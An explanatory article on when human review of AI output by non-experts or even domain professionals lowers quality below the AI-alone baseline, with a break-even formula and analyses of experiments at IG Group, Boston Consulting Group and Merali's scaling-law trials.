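# When non-expert human review makes AI output worse than no review

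## How a review can lower the quality of AI output

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it, as when an editor goes through a drafted article or a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis. Organisations add these checks because AI systems make mistakes and because somebody has to answer for the result. In some fields the law requires them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges people to oversee high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). A review can nevertheless make the output worse, although it is natural to assume that the worst a reviewer can do is miss an error that was already there.

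A review can lower the quality of AI output whenever the reviewer can change it. A person who rewrites a sound paragraph or overrules a correct diagnosis adds an error that the AI had not made. If this happens often enough, the reviewed work is worse than it would have been without review. The German verb *verschlimmbessern* means to make something worse by trying to improve it. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, applies the word to radiologists, baggage screeners and others who work with accurate AI systems but perform worse than those systems do alone.

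### Reviewers, distance and the baseline

Here, a review is any step in which a person sees an AI output and may approve it, change it, reject it or pass it to someone else. Human oversight is broader. Gaube and colleagues define it as monitoring an AI system and intervening when risks appear, with interventions ranging from correcting one output to retraining the whole system. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, and they warn that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases themselves. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

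The natural comparison for a review is the AI-only baseline, the quality of the AI's output when nobody changes or filters it. A review is worth the time it takes if it leaves quality above this baseline, and it does harm if it leaves quality below it, even when the reviewer works carefully and catches many errors.

A non-expert reviewer is someone who lacks the knowledge to judge a particular task. A senior software developer is an expert reviewer of code but may be a non-expert reviewer of an advertisement. Knowledge distance is how far the reviewer's own field lies from the field of the output. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) used the idea to sort the staff of a British firm into insiders, adjacent outsiders and distant outsiders. The insiders were web analysts who regularly wrote articles for the company's site, as *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon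 and Bojinov, 2026) explains. Marketing specialists were adjacent outsiders because they shared a vocabulary about customers with the analysts, while data scientists and developers were distant outsiders. These three groups can be ranked, but knowledge distance has no unit, and it would be hard to say whether a lawyer is further from marketing than a programmer is.

### Why a study needs three arms

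Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors diagnose better with an AI system than without it. This doesn't show whether the doctors improve on the AI's own diagnoses. Whether the AI helps people and whether people help the AI are separate questions, and they often have different answers. Testing both requires three groups, or arms, working on the same cases: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Comparing people with the AI against people alone answers the first question, and comparing them against the AI alone answers the second.

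Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online and gave each of them 30 items to classify. Some worked unaided, and others saw an AI's answer beside each item. The AI was a mock-up with fixed answers, 22 of which (73%) were right. On one task, telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, according to figures that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, took from the experiment. The AI helped people, but they would have been right 73% of the time if they had copied all its answers. On another task, naming birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. This is an example of complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either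 alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it, which would explain the difference. The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary review. It had only about 25 people for each combination of task and arm, and the experimenters told them that the AI was 90% accurate. The combined scores of 69% and 90% also appear to come from workers who got extra notes on the kinds of item where the AI tended to fail, which is more help than most reviewers have.

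A study can show whether human review adds quality only if it also measures the AI working alone, and few studies do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons between people with generative AI and people alone, and only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI alone. In that subset, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Leaving out the AI-only measurement can be reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, since a manager may only want to know whether the AI helps the staff.

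The AI-only baseline takes some care to measure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, ran into this problem while designing a commercial test of how well job candidates work with AI. They needed to know how often a candidate could pass a question by sending back the AI's own reply. An AI's answers vary from run to run, and they calculate that even five failures in five runs are consistent with a true success rate of almost 45%. Success also depends on how the AI is prompted. Simply pasting in the task failed on ten of their 16 questions, but the strongest low-effort strategies the team could construct failed in every condition on only three of those ten. An experimenter who gives a model one bare prompt may therefore set the baseline too low and overestimate what reviewers contribute. When people chat freely with a model, their questions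 shape its output, so there is no single AI-only output to compare against and the experimenter has to choose one.

### Harmful correction and false acceptance

A reviewer can fail in two ways. They can change a right or good output into a wrong or worse one (a harmful correction), or they can approve a wrong output (a false acceptance).

False acceptances and harmful corrections have very different effects relative to the AI-only baseline. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A reviewer who approves everything passes on 900 right answers, the same number as with no reviewer. A reviewer who misses all the errors and also "corrects" 20 right answers passes on 880. Only harmful corrections can push the output below the baseline. False acceptances make the review worthless, which is hard to notice because the reviewer's signature looks the same whether or not the check worked. Gaube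 and colleagues describe an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. If this illusion leads a manager to drop a second safeguard, the process as a whole may become less safe, though the loss then comes from the missing safeguard rather than from the reviewer's corrections.

When a reviewer accepts a wrong AI answer, it can look like damage done by the AI if the results are compared with those of people working alone. In the bird task, Cabrera and colleagues included two species of woodpecker that the AI mostly got wrong. Workers who saw only its answers did significantly worse on those birds than workers without any AI, so many people could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart but accepted the wrong label. The AI's answers made these workers less accurate, but anyone using its labels without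 review would have had the same errors.

Research on automated aids began with this second failure, accepting faulty advice, which is known as automation bias. The In-Mind article argues that the emphasis has to shift as AI systems improve, because reviewers will more often disagree with correct answers.

A reviewer can also correctly spot an error but replace it with another. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports both this and needless changes to correct items, in a setting where the reviewer was an AI model checking logical formulas. Such failed repairs do not lower the number of right answers, but they mean that errors caught and errors removed need to be counted separately.

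### The break-even rule

If every output is either right or wrong, four probabilities determine whether a review raises accuracy. The AI is right with probability p. The reviewer catches a wrong output with probability d and corrects a caught error with probability r. The reviewer makes a right output wrong with probability f, which does not include rewording that leaves the output right.

Right outputs make up a share p of the total, and a fraction 1 − f of them survive the review. Wrong outputs make up the remaining 1 − p, and the reviewer catches and repairs a fraction dr of those. Adding the two gives

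accuracy after review = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dr

Subtracting p, the accuracy with no review, leaves the change that the reviewer makes:

change = (1 − p)dr − pf

This is the share of outputs repaired minus the share spoiled. False acceptances have no term of their own in it; they only keep the first term small. The change is positive when (1 − p)dr is larger than pf, which rearranges to

dr / f > p / (1 − p)

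The left side is the rate at which the reviewer corrects wrong outputs divided by the rate at which the reviewer spoils right ones. The right side is the odds that the AI is right, which rise steeply as its accuracy approaches 100%. The odds are about 2.3 for an AI that is right 70% of the time, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

In this example, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, fixes 70% of those caught, and introduces errors into 5% of correct outputs. The results below are for 2,000 outputs from a weaker and a stronger model.

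| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 70 | 95 |
| Errors caught | 360 | 60 |
| Errors repaired | 252 | 42 |
| Right after review | 1,582 (79.1%) | 1,847 (92.4%) |

The same reviewer, working in the same way, raises the weaker model's accuracy by nine points and lowers the stronger model's by almost three, because the stronger model leaves few errors to fix and many more right answers to spoil. The reviewer fixes 42% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a ratio of 8.4. Review does harm when the AI's odds of being right exceed that ratio, meaning it is right more than about 89% of the time.

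Catching more errors helps only up to a point. A reviewer who fixed every error but spoiled 5% of correct outputs would break even with a model that was about 95% accurate. As models improve, it matters more that reviewers leave correct outputs alone. If the reviewer in the table caught errors at the same rate as before, they would have to cut the share of correct outputs they spoil from 5% to below 2.2% to improve on the 95% model, and to below about 0.4% to improve on a 99% model.

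Measured rates suggest that the example is not a harsh one. In the study behind *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If every objection had led to a change, and every change to a wrong assessment had put it right, their break-even point would have been an AI that is right about 81% of the time. (In practice the experts often left their own ratings as they were, so an objection is not yet a correction.)

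*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough test of the rule on a larger body of data. It reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person's own view was wrong, and people then adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. People therefore overturned about 18% of the AI's right answers and corrected about 45% of its wrong ones. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 2.5, below the 3.3 odds that the AI was right, so the rule implies that accuracy fell from 77% to roughly 73.5%. This calculation uses averages across very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did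 beat the AI. Taking advice also differs from editing a draft. Still, the people in these studies included dermatologists and endoscopists, and resistance to correct advice was common across the datasets.

The rule can also guide a single decision. Peh and colleagues treat checking as a signal detection problem, in which the checker has to pick out a faint signal from noise. When all errors cost the same, a checker should change a statement only if the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than the odds that the AI was right to begin with. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the statement would have to look at least 19 times as typical of an error as of a correct answer, and more than that if repairs often fail. A reviewer who followed this standard would never do net harm, but it is hard to meet for someone who doesn't know what good output in the field looks like, because a correct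 but unfamiliar choice and a real mistake can look the same to them. Peh and colleagues also note that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, since someone who objected to everything would get full marks.

A model that leaves out harmful corrections can favor review at much lower AI error rates. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts. It assumes that repaired drafts are always sound and that checking never harms a sound draft. In the terms used above, r is 1 and f is 0, so checking can never lower accuracy, and the only reason to stop is the time it takes. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600, checking saves time as long as the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. The reviewer in the table, however, lowers accuracy once the AI's error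 rate falls below 11%, even if the review takes no time.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts every error equally, although a missed tumour and a needless second scan differ in how much harm they do. It also applies only to outputs that are either right or wrong, and much of what people review is neither. Editing can make an article a little duller, or make one paragraph clearer and the next less persuasive. Reviewed work of this kind should still be compared with the AI-only baseline, but the measure should be the average change in quality across all outputs, including those the reviewer left untouched. A failed repair can now count against the review, because it can make a poor text worse.

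Reviewers may also know things that the AI does not. A doctor has seen the patient walk into the room, and an account manager remembers what the client complained about last year. This information raises d and r for the cases it applies to. It can also make a reviewer seem worse in an experiment than they are in practice, if the experimenter bases the answer key on the same information the AI had and so counts a well-founded change as harmful.

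Finally, the four probabilities can change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so d may fall as the AI improves. If the reviewer in the table caught 30% of errors instead of 60% and spoiled as many right outputs as before, the break-even point would drop from 89% to about 81%. But a reviewer who expects few errors may also interfere less, which would lower f and raise the break-even point. Both effects need to be measured with the model and reviewers actually in use. The value of p also needs to be measured for each kind of question, because a model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often on one kind, and a reviewer who does harm overall could still help there.

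### Raters as reviewers

People also review AI output during training, before a product reaches any customer. A developer shows a rater two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The rater's choice is called a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A common version sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a wide gap gives near certainty. The developer then trains the AI to produce answers that score highly. The rater is therefore a reviewer, but one who doesn't edit. Picking the worse answer affects more than that pair, because the reward model applies what it learned from the labels to answers that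 no person has seen. Random errors partly cancel out over many labels, but errors that raters share do not. If raters who cannot check the facts tend to prefer the more confident answer, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, and training will push the AI towards confidence. The AI-only baseline here is the model before preference training.

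## Technology staff writing marketing articles with AI

In 2024, IG Group, a British derivatives trading firm, had 78 employees write for its website, which most of them had never done. Vendraminelli and colleagues designed the experiment with the firm's AI team to test whether a generative AI tool would let outsiders match the people who regularly do this work. The participants were 12 web analysts (the insiders), 26 marketing specialists (the adjacent outsiders) and 40 technology specialists (the distant outsiders). If the distance between people's knowledge and the task matters, the technology specialists should gain the least from the tool.

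Each participant first outlined an article, choosing its structure, headings and keywords, and then wrote it. The researchers decided at random who could use IG's own AI tool and who had to work without it. Outlines and articles both received grades from 1 to 5. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, writes that the researchers judged the articles for clarity and writing competence, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) has IG executives doing the rating. Together, the two accounts give these average grades:

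| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article without AI | – | – | 3.38 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

Neither account gives figures for the articles that web analysts and marketing specialists wrote unaided, though Harvard Business Review says the web analysts did best. It also reverses the technologists' two article grades, but Rand clearly gives 3.42 as the grade with AI, and the two grades barely differ.

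With AI, both groups of outsiders, the marketing specialists and the technologists, improved their outlines by more than a point and overtook web analysts who worked without it. In the articles, marketing specialists with AI came within 0.04 points of the web analysts, but the technologists finished half a point behind, a gap of about 13%. AI hardly changed the quality of the technologists' articles.

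With AI, the average time across all participants fell from about 63 minutes to 23 for an outline, and from 87 minutes to 22 for an article. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, they produced articles of the same quality in a quarter of the time, which a manager might reasonably count as a success.

### What the technologists did with the drafts

The researchers interviewed participants before and after the writing. Bojinov, who co-wrote the study, and Candelon report that technologists treated the article like technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They cut "marketing spin" and calls to action, such as invitations to open an account. They also shortened articles below the length that helps a page rank well in search results. One participant cut large parts of the AI's text because they preferred clear, direct articles.

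A data scientist made the opposite kind of change. The AI had suggested some catchy opening hooks. The data scientist admitted not fully understanding what it was doing and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

If the AI's text was good marketing copy, these corrections made it worse. A programmer might understandably delete a sentence that repeats a product's benefits, because it would be padding in a technical manual. Someone who has worked in marketing is more likely to see its purpose.

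Olga Pirog, who was IG's global head of data and AI transformation, told Harvard Business Review that the marketing specialists already knew what good content looked like but had little experience of writing it. The outline grades are consistent with this. Without AI, marketing specialists' outlines scored about the same as technologists' (3.04 against 3.02), so their background did not help them much in writing an outline from scratch. It may have helped more when they had a draft to judge. They may also be better writers than technologists, and the grades for articles written without AI would show whether they are.

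### Why outlining showed no such gap

An outline follows a template. Edward McFowland III, another author of the study, told Rand that technologists are used to such structured thinking, whereas writing is looser and more creative. One participant compared outlining to imagining a marathon and writing to running it. People using AI for an outline mainly had to recognise whether a proposed topic was good enough. For the article, they had to make many small decisions about tone and emphasis, which rely on knowledge that is hard to write down.

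The three groups' grades, which ranged only from 4.05 to 4.18, fit another explanation just as well. If the AI's outlines were good and hardly anyone changed them, the grades would have been similar however well each group could judge an outline. In that case, the AI made up for the outsiders' lack of expertise by doing the work for them, and the web analysts' expertise added little.

### Did the edits make the AI's text worse?

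Candelon and Bojinov write that technologists often made edits that "inadvertently degraded the content". Testing this requires a grade for the unedited AI drafts as a baseline. The study's abstract doesn't mention such a grade, and neither do the published accounts by Rand, Harvard Business Review, Candelon and Bojinov, or the workplace publication Charter. The public evidence for the claim is therefore the interviews.

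The grades fit two explanations, depending on what the AI's unedited articles would have earned. If they would have earned about 3.4, the technologists left the quality unchanged and the web analysts raised it by half a point, so a firm should have web analysts edit the drafts. If they would have earned 3.9, the web analysts added almost nothing and the technologists lowered the grade by half a point, so a firm could save time by publishing the drafts unedited.

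Some of the other reports support the first explanation. According to Harvard Business Review, many technologists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions because they lacked the judgment to adapt them. Those who pasted the text unchanged can't have made it worse. Bojinov told Charter that people using AI in a field they don't understand "are just performing at the baseline of the model", and that they may catch blatant mistakes but generally can't improve the output.

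Some technologists probably pasted the AI's text unchanged, while others edited it. To take an invented example, if half pasted the text and the other half made edits that lowered scores by 0.4 points per article, the group would have averaged 0.2 points below the baseline. Bojinov's remark would then be roughly right about the group, even though half its members made the text worse. A group average can therefore hide harmful corrections among people who mostly leave the text alone.

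The technologists' grades without AI are weak evidence that their editing harmed the tool's drafts. Technologists who used the tool scored only 0.04 points higher than those who did not. If the tool alone wrote much better marketing copy than a technologist does, those who used it must have spoiled some of its work. Pirog described its output as "solid first drafts", which expert writers at IG refined after the study, but a solid first draft could score 3.4 or 3.9 on this scale. If IG kept the raw drafts, graders could still score them to show whether the technologists made them worse. The same comparison matters for the professionals in the next section, who revised drafts from thirteen language models.

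### A small sample and the firm's own standard

The groups were small, especially the web analysts. If half of each group had the AI tool, the comparison among those using it included six web analysts, 13 marketing specialists and 20 technologists. If grades within each group had a standard deviation of 0.6 points (an illustrative assumption), the gap between technologists and marketing specialists would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points. The observed gap of 0.5 points would just exceed that, consistent with Charter's report that the technologists lagged "significantly" behind.

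The finding that marketing specialists matched the web analysts is less certain. On the same assumption, the margin of error for that comparison is almost 0.6 points. The marketing specialists could have been half a point worse, a gap as large as the one that gave the "GenAI wall" its name, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

Quality in this experiment was also measured by IG's standards. That is sensible for an employee writing on the company's behalf, but it makes the interviews harder to interpret. The technologists cut text to make articles clearer, and clarity was one of the grading criteria. Missing calls to action and poor search ranking would mostly affect how many people found the article and opened an account, and none of the descriptions of the experiment reports those figures. So the edits that Candelon and Bojinov criticise may not be what lowered the grades.

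Readers might also disagree with the firm about which deletions are harmful. Someone deciding whether to trade derivatives could be better off with an article that contains less marketing spin. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on the article's purpose, and a reviewer who never learned that purpose may make the article worse for the firm but better for the reader.

### Consultants doing data science

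*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes an experiment on the reverse case, in which business people attempted technical work. In March and April 2024, the researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) data science tasks outside their usual skills. They randomly assigned the consultants to use either ChatGPT with GPT-4 or ordinary web resources such as the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each group received a short training session in its tools. Of the 573 consultants who began, 487 finished. To set a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

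Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding.** Write Python code to clean and combine two datasets and find the five customers with the highest average value on a given measure. The main score was the weighted share of ten necessary steps that the consultant got right.
- **Statistics.** Find mistakes in an AI-generated analysis plan, interpret graphs and answer questions about probability.
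- **Prediction.** Use past results to estimate how predictable international football matches were. The score depended on how close the answers came to those of the data scientists.

The table shows how far each group fell short of the data scientists, in percentage points (for prediction, in hundredths of the error score).

| Task | Without AI | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
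| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

These gains are far larger than the technologists' 0.04 points at IG and come from a much bigger sample. However, GPT-4 Turbo graded the parts without a simple right or wrong answer. A data scientist checked the automated grading, but an AI grader might still favour answers written with a closely related model.

As at IG, it is unclear what the people contributed. Wiles and colleagues state that ChatGPT would get every task wrong if a participant let it answer alone, while BCG (2024) says more cautiously that it could not fully automate the tasks. Neither scores ChatGPT alone on the scale used for the consultants. This matters most for coding, where a wrong answer could still earn credit for nine of the ten steps. Only five of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT got a perfect score. If ChatGPT alone always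 failed, as Wiles and colleagues state, those five did better than it would have. For the other 162, the partial credit could have come mainly from ChatGPT, and some may have lowered the score it would have earned by itself.

Part of the statistics task resembled a review. Consultants had to find errors in an analysis plan of the kind an AI might produce, and the researchers told them not to paste the questions into ChatGPT. Consultants without AI fell 42 points short on this part, and those who could consult ChatGPT closed 39 points of that gap. A non-expert reviewer with an AI assistant may therefore be much better at catching errors than one without. But the exercise did not measure how often consultants would object to a sound plan, and the break-even rule depends on that as much as on the errors they catch.

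In a test afterwards without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it did no better on technical questions than those who had not, which suggests they learned little from the experience. They also overestimated the tool more. For four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they rated its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. A few hours with an AI may give people enough confidence to take on unfamiliar work without teaching them to recognise when the AI has failed.

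### How much knowledge distance explains

The BCG results support the idea of knowledge distance in one respect. Consultants who could already code and used ChatGPT finished only 5 points behind the data scientists in both coding and statistics. But the least experienced often gained the most. On statistics, ChatGPT added 31 points for people who had never coded and about 16 for competent coders.

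On the more open-ended prediction task, the order reversed. People who had never coded gained 9 points, too little to distinguish from no gain, while competent coders gained 27. The difference is not statistically significant, but it resembles the pattern at IG, where AI helped everyone with the structured task but helped outsiders from a distant field little with the open-ended one. Feedback may be part of the reason. Even a novice can tell that something is wrong when code fails to run, but may not notice that an article has lost its best lines, because it still reads like an article.

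The IG experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The technologists knew less about marketing than the marketing specialists, but they also preferred a different style and may have cared less about the result. Teaching half of the technologists some marketing before they wrote would separate a lack of knowledge from a difference in taste. If the trained half still cut the calls to action, taste would be the better explanation.

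Working in a familiar field doesn't guarantee good judgment of AI output either. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 758 BCG consultants worked on tasks similar to their daily work. One task was a brand strategy case in which the crucial clue was in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a brief introduction to prompting. The AI handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

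People may find AI most useful in the fields they know least. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) describes researchers who worked across two disciplines. Eighty percent were highly confident in their main field but only about 27% in their second, where they found AI most helpful. One participant learned little from it about operations management but found it educational on labour economics. This is compatible with the results at IG, because a newcomer who knows little can learn a lot from an AI but has little to add to what it wrote. However, the researchers were describing how helpful the AI felt, and wrong explanations are hardest to spot in an unfamiliar field.

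## Professionals revising drafts from thirteen language models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) collected grades for the AI alone on the same scale used for the people, which neither the IG nor the BCG experiment did. Merali, an economist at Yale, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5, so the trial could also show how people's work changes as the AI they use improves.

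Most participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. They needed at least a year's experience in their occupation, a salary above $40,000, and a pass on a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. About 79% reported three or more years of experience. Unlike the technologists at IG, they were working in their own field, so the trial covers reviewers who know the subject but may be weaker at the task than the AI.

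Merali set nine tasks. Some needed outside tools, such as a spreadsheet for building a project timetable. The others, which the quality comparison uses, needed only analysis and writing. One of these asked a data analyst to compare four designs for an online grocer's checkout page and recommend one. Another asked a consultant to plan a cosmetics firm's response to a viral video about skin irritation. Each answer was a memo of 250 to 500 words.

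Participants earned nothing for work graded 0 or 1 out of 7, $30 for work graded 5 or higher, and $15 for anything in between. The graders worked in the same field and had more than five years' experience. They graded the answers that models wrote alone with the same scoring guide, but Merali does not report whether they knew which answers those were. Graders who knew could have been harsher on the AI or more generous to it.

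### The same grade whichever model people used

On the analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali ranked the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. Among people with AI, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a change of −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the models worked alone, the same increase raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6.

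The two results imply a crossover, in which people improve the weakest models' work and worsen the strongest models' work. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone and the strongest scored between 5 and 6, but people who used either group reached about 4.3. The break-even rule implies the same pattern for right-or-wrong answers.

The table shows the size of the effect. The AI-only grades come from the straight line Merali fitted to the models' answers, and the grade for people with AI is held at 4.35.

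| Training compute (operations) | AI alone | People with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.46 | 4.35 | +0.89 |
| 10²⁴ | 3.97 | 4.35 | +0.38 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.48 | 4.35 | −0.13 |
| 10²⁶ | 5.00 | 4.35 | −0.65 |

At the top of the table, people and AI together did better than either did alone, a result called complementarity. Two other experiments also found that people improved on the results of the AI they worked with. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with the AI also raised people's scores on questions that it could not solve. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people used an AI assistant to find answers in a document, and they were more accurate than the assistant alone at every model size. Those questions had unambiguous answers, and people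 could open the document or ask the assistant again. Someone revising a strategy memo has no such way to check whether a change improved it.

### How certain is the crossover?

Merali posted a summary of the trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, on the forum LessWrong and explained in reply to a comment that each point in the charts was the average for one model. The fitted line need not pass through the middle of the points, because the regression gives more weight to models with more answers and adjusts for some models having received harder tasks. This explains why the lines look slightly off, but it doesn't show how far chance could have moved them.

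The published tables allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in each model's average grade. Grades had a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. People with AI completed 167 of the analysis and writing tasks, or about 13 per model, so each model's average has a 95% margin of error of about one point. The AI-only averages are no more precise, because they come from 109 answers by 11 of the models, or about ten each. With this much noise, the highest of the 11 averages is probably due partly to luck, and the models that scored above 6 may not have been quite that good.

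The slopes are more reliable because they use all the answers. They differ by 0.54 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a margin of error of about 0.43. So people very probably contributed less as the models grew, but it is less certain that they made the best models' work worse. If a typical model in the trial used 10²⁵ operations, the loss of 0.65 points in the last row of the table has a margin of error of about 0.6. On the fitted line, a model would need almost 10²⁸ operations to score a 6, far more than any model available in 2025. Some models may really be better than the line predicts, since compute leaves out improvements in training methods, but the true loss with the best models is probably smaller than the 1.65 points between 6 and 4.35.

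One or two unusual models could also have produced the slopes. The smallest and largest models have the most influence on a slope, and Merali does not report the results without them.

When Merali measured progress by release date instead of compute, grades on the same tasks rose by 0.032 points a month, or almost 0.4 a year. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat result, because the calculation includes the people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Their low grades pull down the start of the line, so it would slope upwards even if every model helped equally. Repeating the calculation with only the people who had AI would show whether newer models helped them more.

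Merali describes the trial as preregistered. Recording the plan before the data come in normally guards against picking out a striking comparison afterwards. However, the registry number in the paper belongs to Merali's July 2024 entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, which describes an earlier trial with translators. The May 2025 entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, fits the trial with professionals better. It lists the grade as a main outcome, but it plans for 250 people in five occupations and 16 groups, and its public part does not mention grading the models alone. The full analysis plan, which is not public, may cover this. For now, the crossover is best treated as a finding that needs a second trial, while the flat grades of people with AI concern an outcome that Merali named in advance.

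### Why better models did not produce better memos

Merali writes that participants "actively degrade" the strongest models' output. This claim is stronger than the data support, because participants had a chatbot they could use as much or as little as they liked, rather than a finished draft to revise. On average, they rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5. The AI-only answers were separate replies to the same tasks. Some participants may have written most of the memo themselves, or given the model worse instructions than the task description itself.

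Low use of the AI can't explain the whole pattern, though. Suppose some people submitted the AI's answer unchanged and the rest ignored it and earned the usual 3.52. For the average to be 4.35, 42% would have had to submit the AI's answer if the model earns 5.5 alone, and 85% if it earns 4.5. People would have had to use the better model half as often, which seems unlikely. With a model that earns 3.5, no mixture of the two groups could reach 4.35.

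Another possibility, which Merali suggests, is that people work towards a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. This would explain why they improved weak drafts to about the same level each time, but it is a poor explanation for what happened with strong ones. The bonus began at a grade of 5, above the average. Someone with a draft worth 5 or 6 could have submitted it at once and earned $30 for a few minutes' work. Rewriting it took longer and could cost them half the money.

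Some people seem to have worked very fast. Across all nine tasks, the average time with AI was only about 100 seconds shorter, out of 1,600, which chance could explain, yet average base earnings per minute rose by half. A minority of very quick submissions would produce both results. If those people mostly pasted the AI's text, the others must have fallen further below the AI-only baseline than the group average did.

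The incentives make more sense if participants could not tell that the AI's memo was better than their own version. Merali proposes something similar, that people can improve work slightly better than their own but pull much better work back towards their own level. A consultant whose own plans earn 3.5 may replace the AI's recommendation with one that seems more sensible but is weaker. This would be harmful correction by people working in their own field. This explanation also fits the weak drafts, where participants could recognise what was missing.

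Participants may also have rewritten good text to make it look like their own. Merali notes that a grade of 0 or 1 typically meant that someone had failed to follow the instructions or that there was "evidence of bot usage". People in the AI groups were allowed to use their assigned model, but some may still have worried that a memo that read like a chatbot's would earn nothing. It is unclear whether participants knew how graders would treat such text.

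The trial was not designed to separate these explanations. Merali's website could monitor how people used the models, and those records might help. Graders could score the last full draft each person got from the model and the memo that person submitted. If the draft scored higher, the person's changes made it worse. If many people never asked for a full draft, the problem was how they used the model.

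The tasks also gave people little chance to use knowledge the AI lacked, because the companies were fictional and the instructions contained nearly all the relevant facts. The result applies most directly to short, self-contained written work and less to projects that last for days and depend on knowing the client.

### Translators who did better with better models

A year earlier, Merali (2024) reported a similar trial with a different result, in a paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali recruited 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each again received one of 13 models or none. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of 7, and its translator earned a bonus if the grades averaged 6 or more.

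Here, better models did improve the translators' work. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised their grades by 0.25 points and cut the time they took by about 12%. The average grade was 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it, a smaller gain than from a tenfold increase in compute. Since the models spanned just over two tenfold increases, the weakest may have added nothing, and most of the benefit would have come from the strongest.

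The two trials conflict less than they seem to. The translators' result rests on 1,391 graded texts and has a margin of error of about 0.06 points. The professionals' result rests on 167 memos, and its slope of −0.03 has a 95% range from about −0.33 to +0.27, which includes the translators' 0.25. The professionals could have benefited from better models as much as the translators did, and a trial this small could easily have missed it. The trial therefore doesn't prove that people cap the quality of AI output. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) develops a theory of why joint work may fail to keep up with better models, but the memos are as compatible with a small gain as with no gain.

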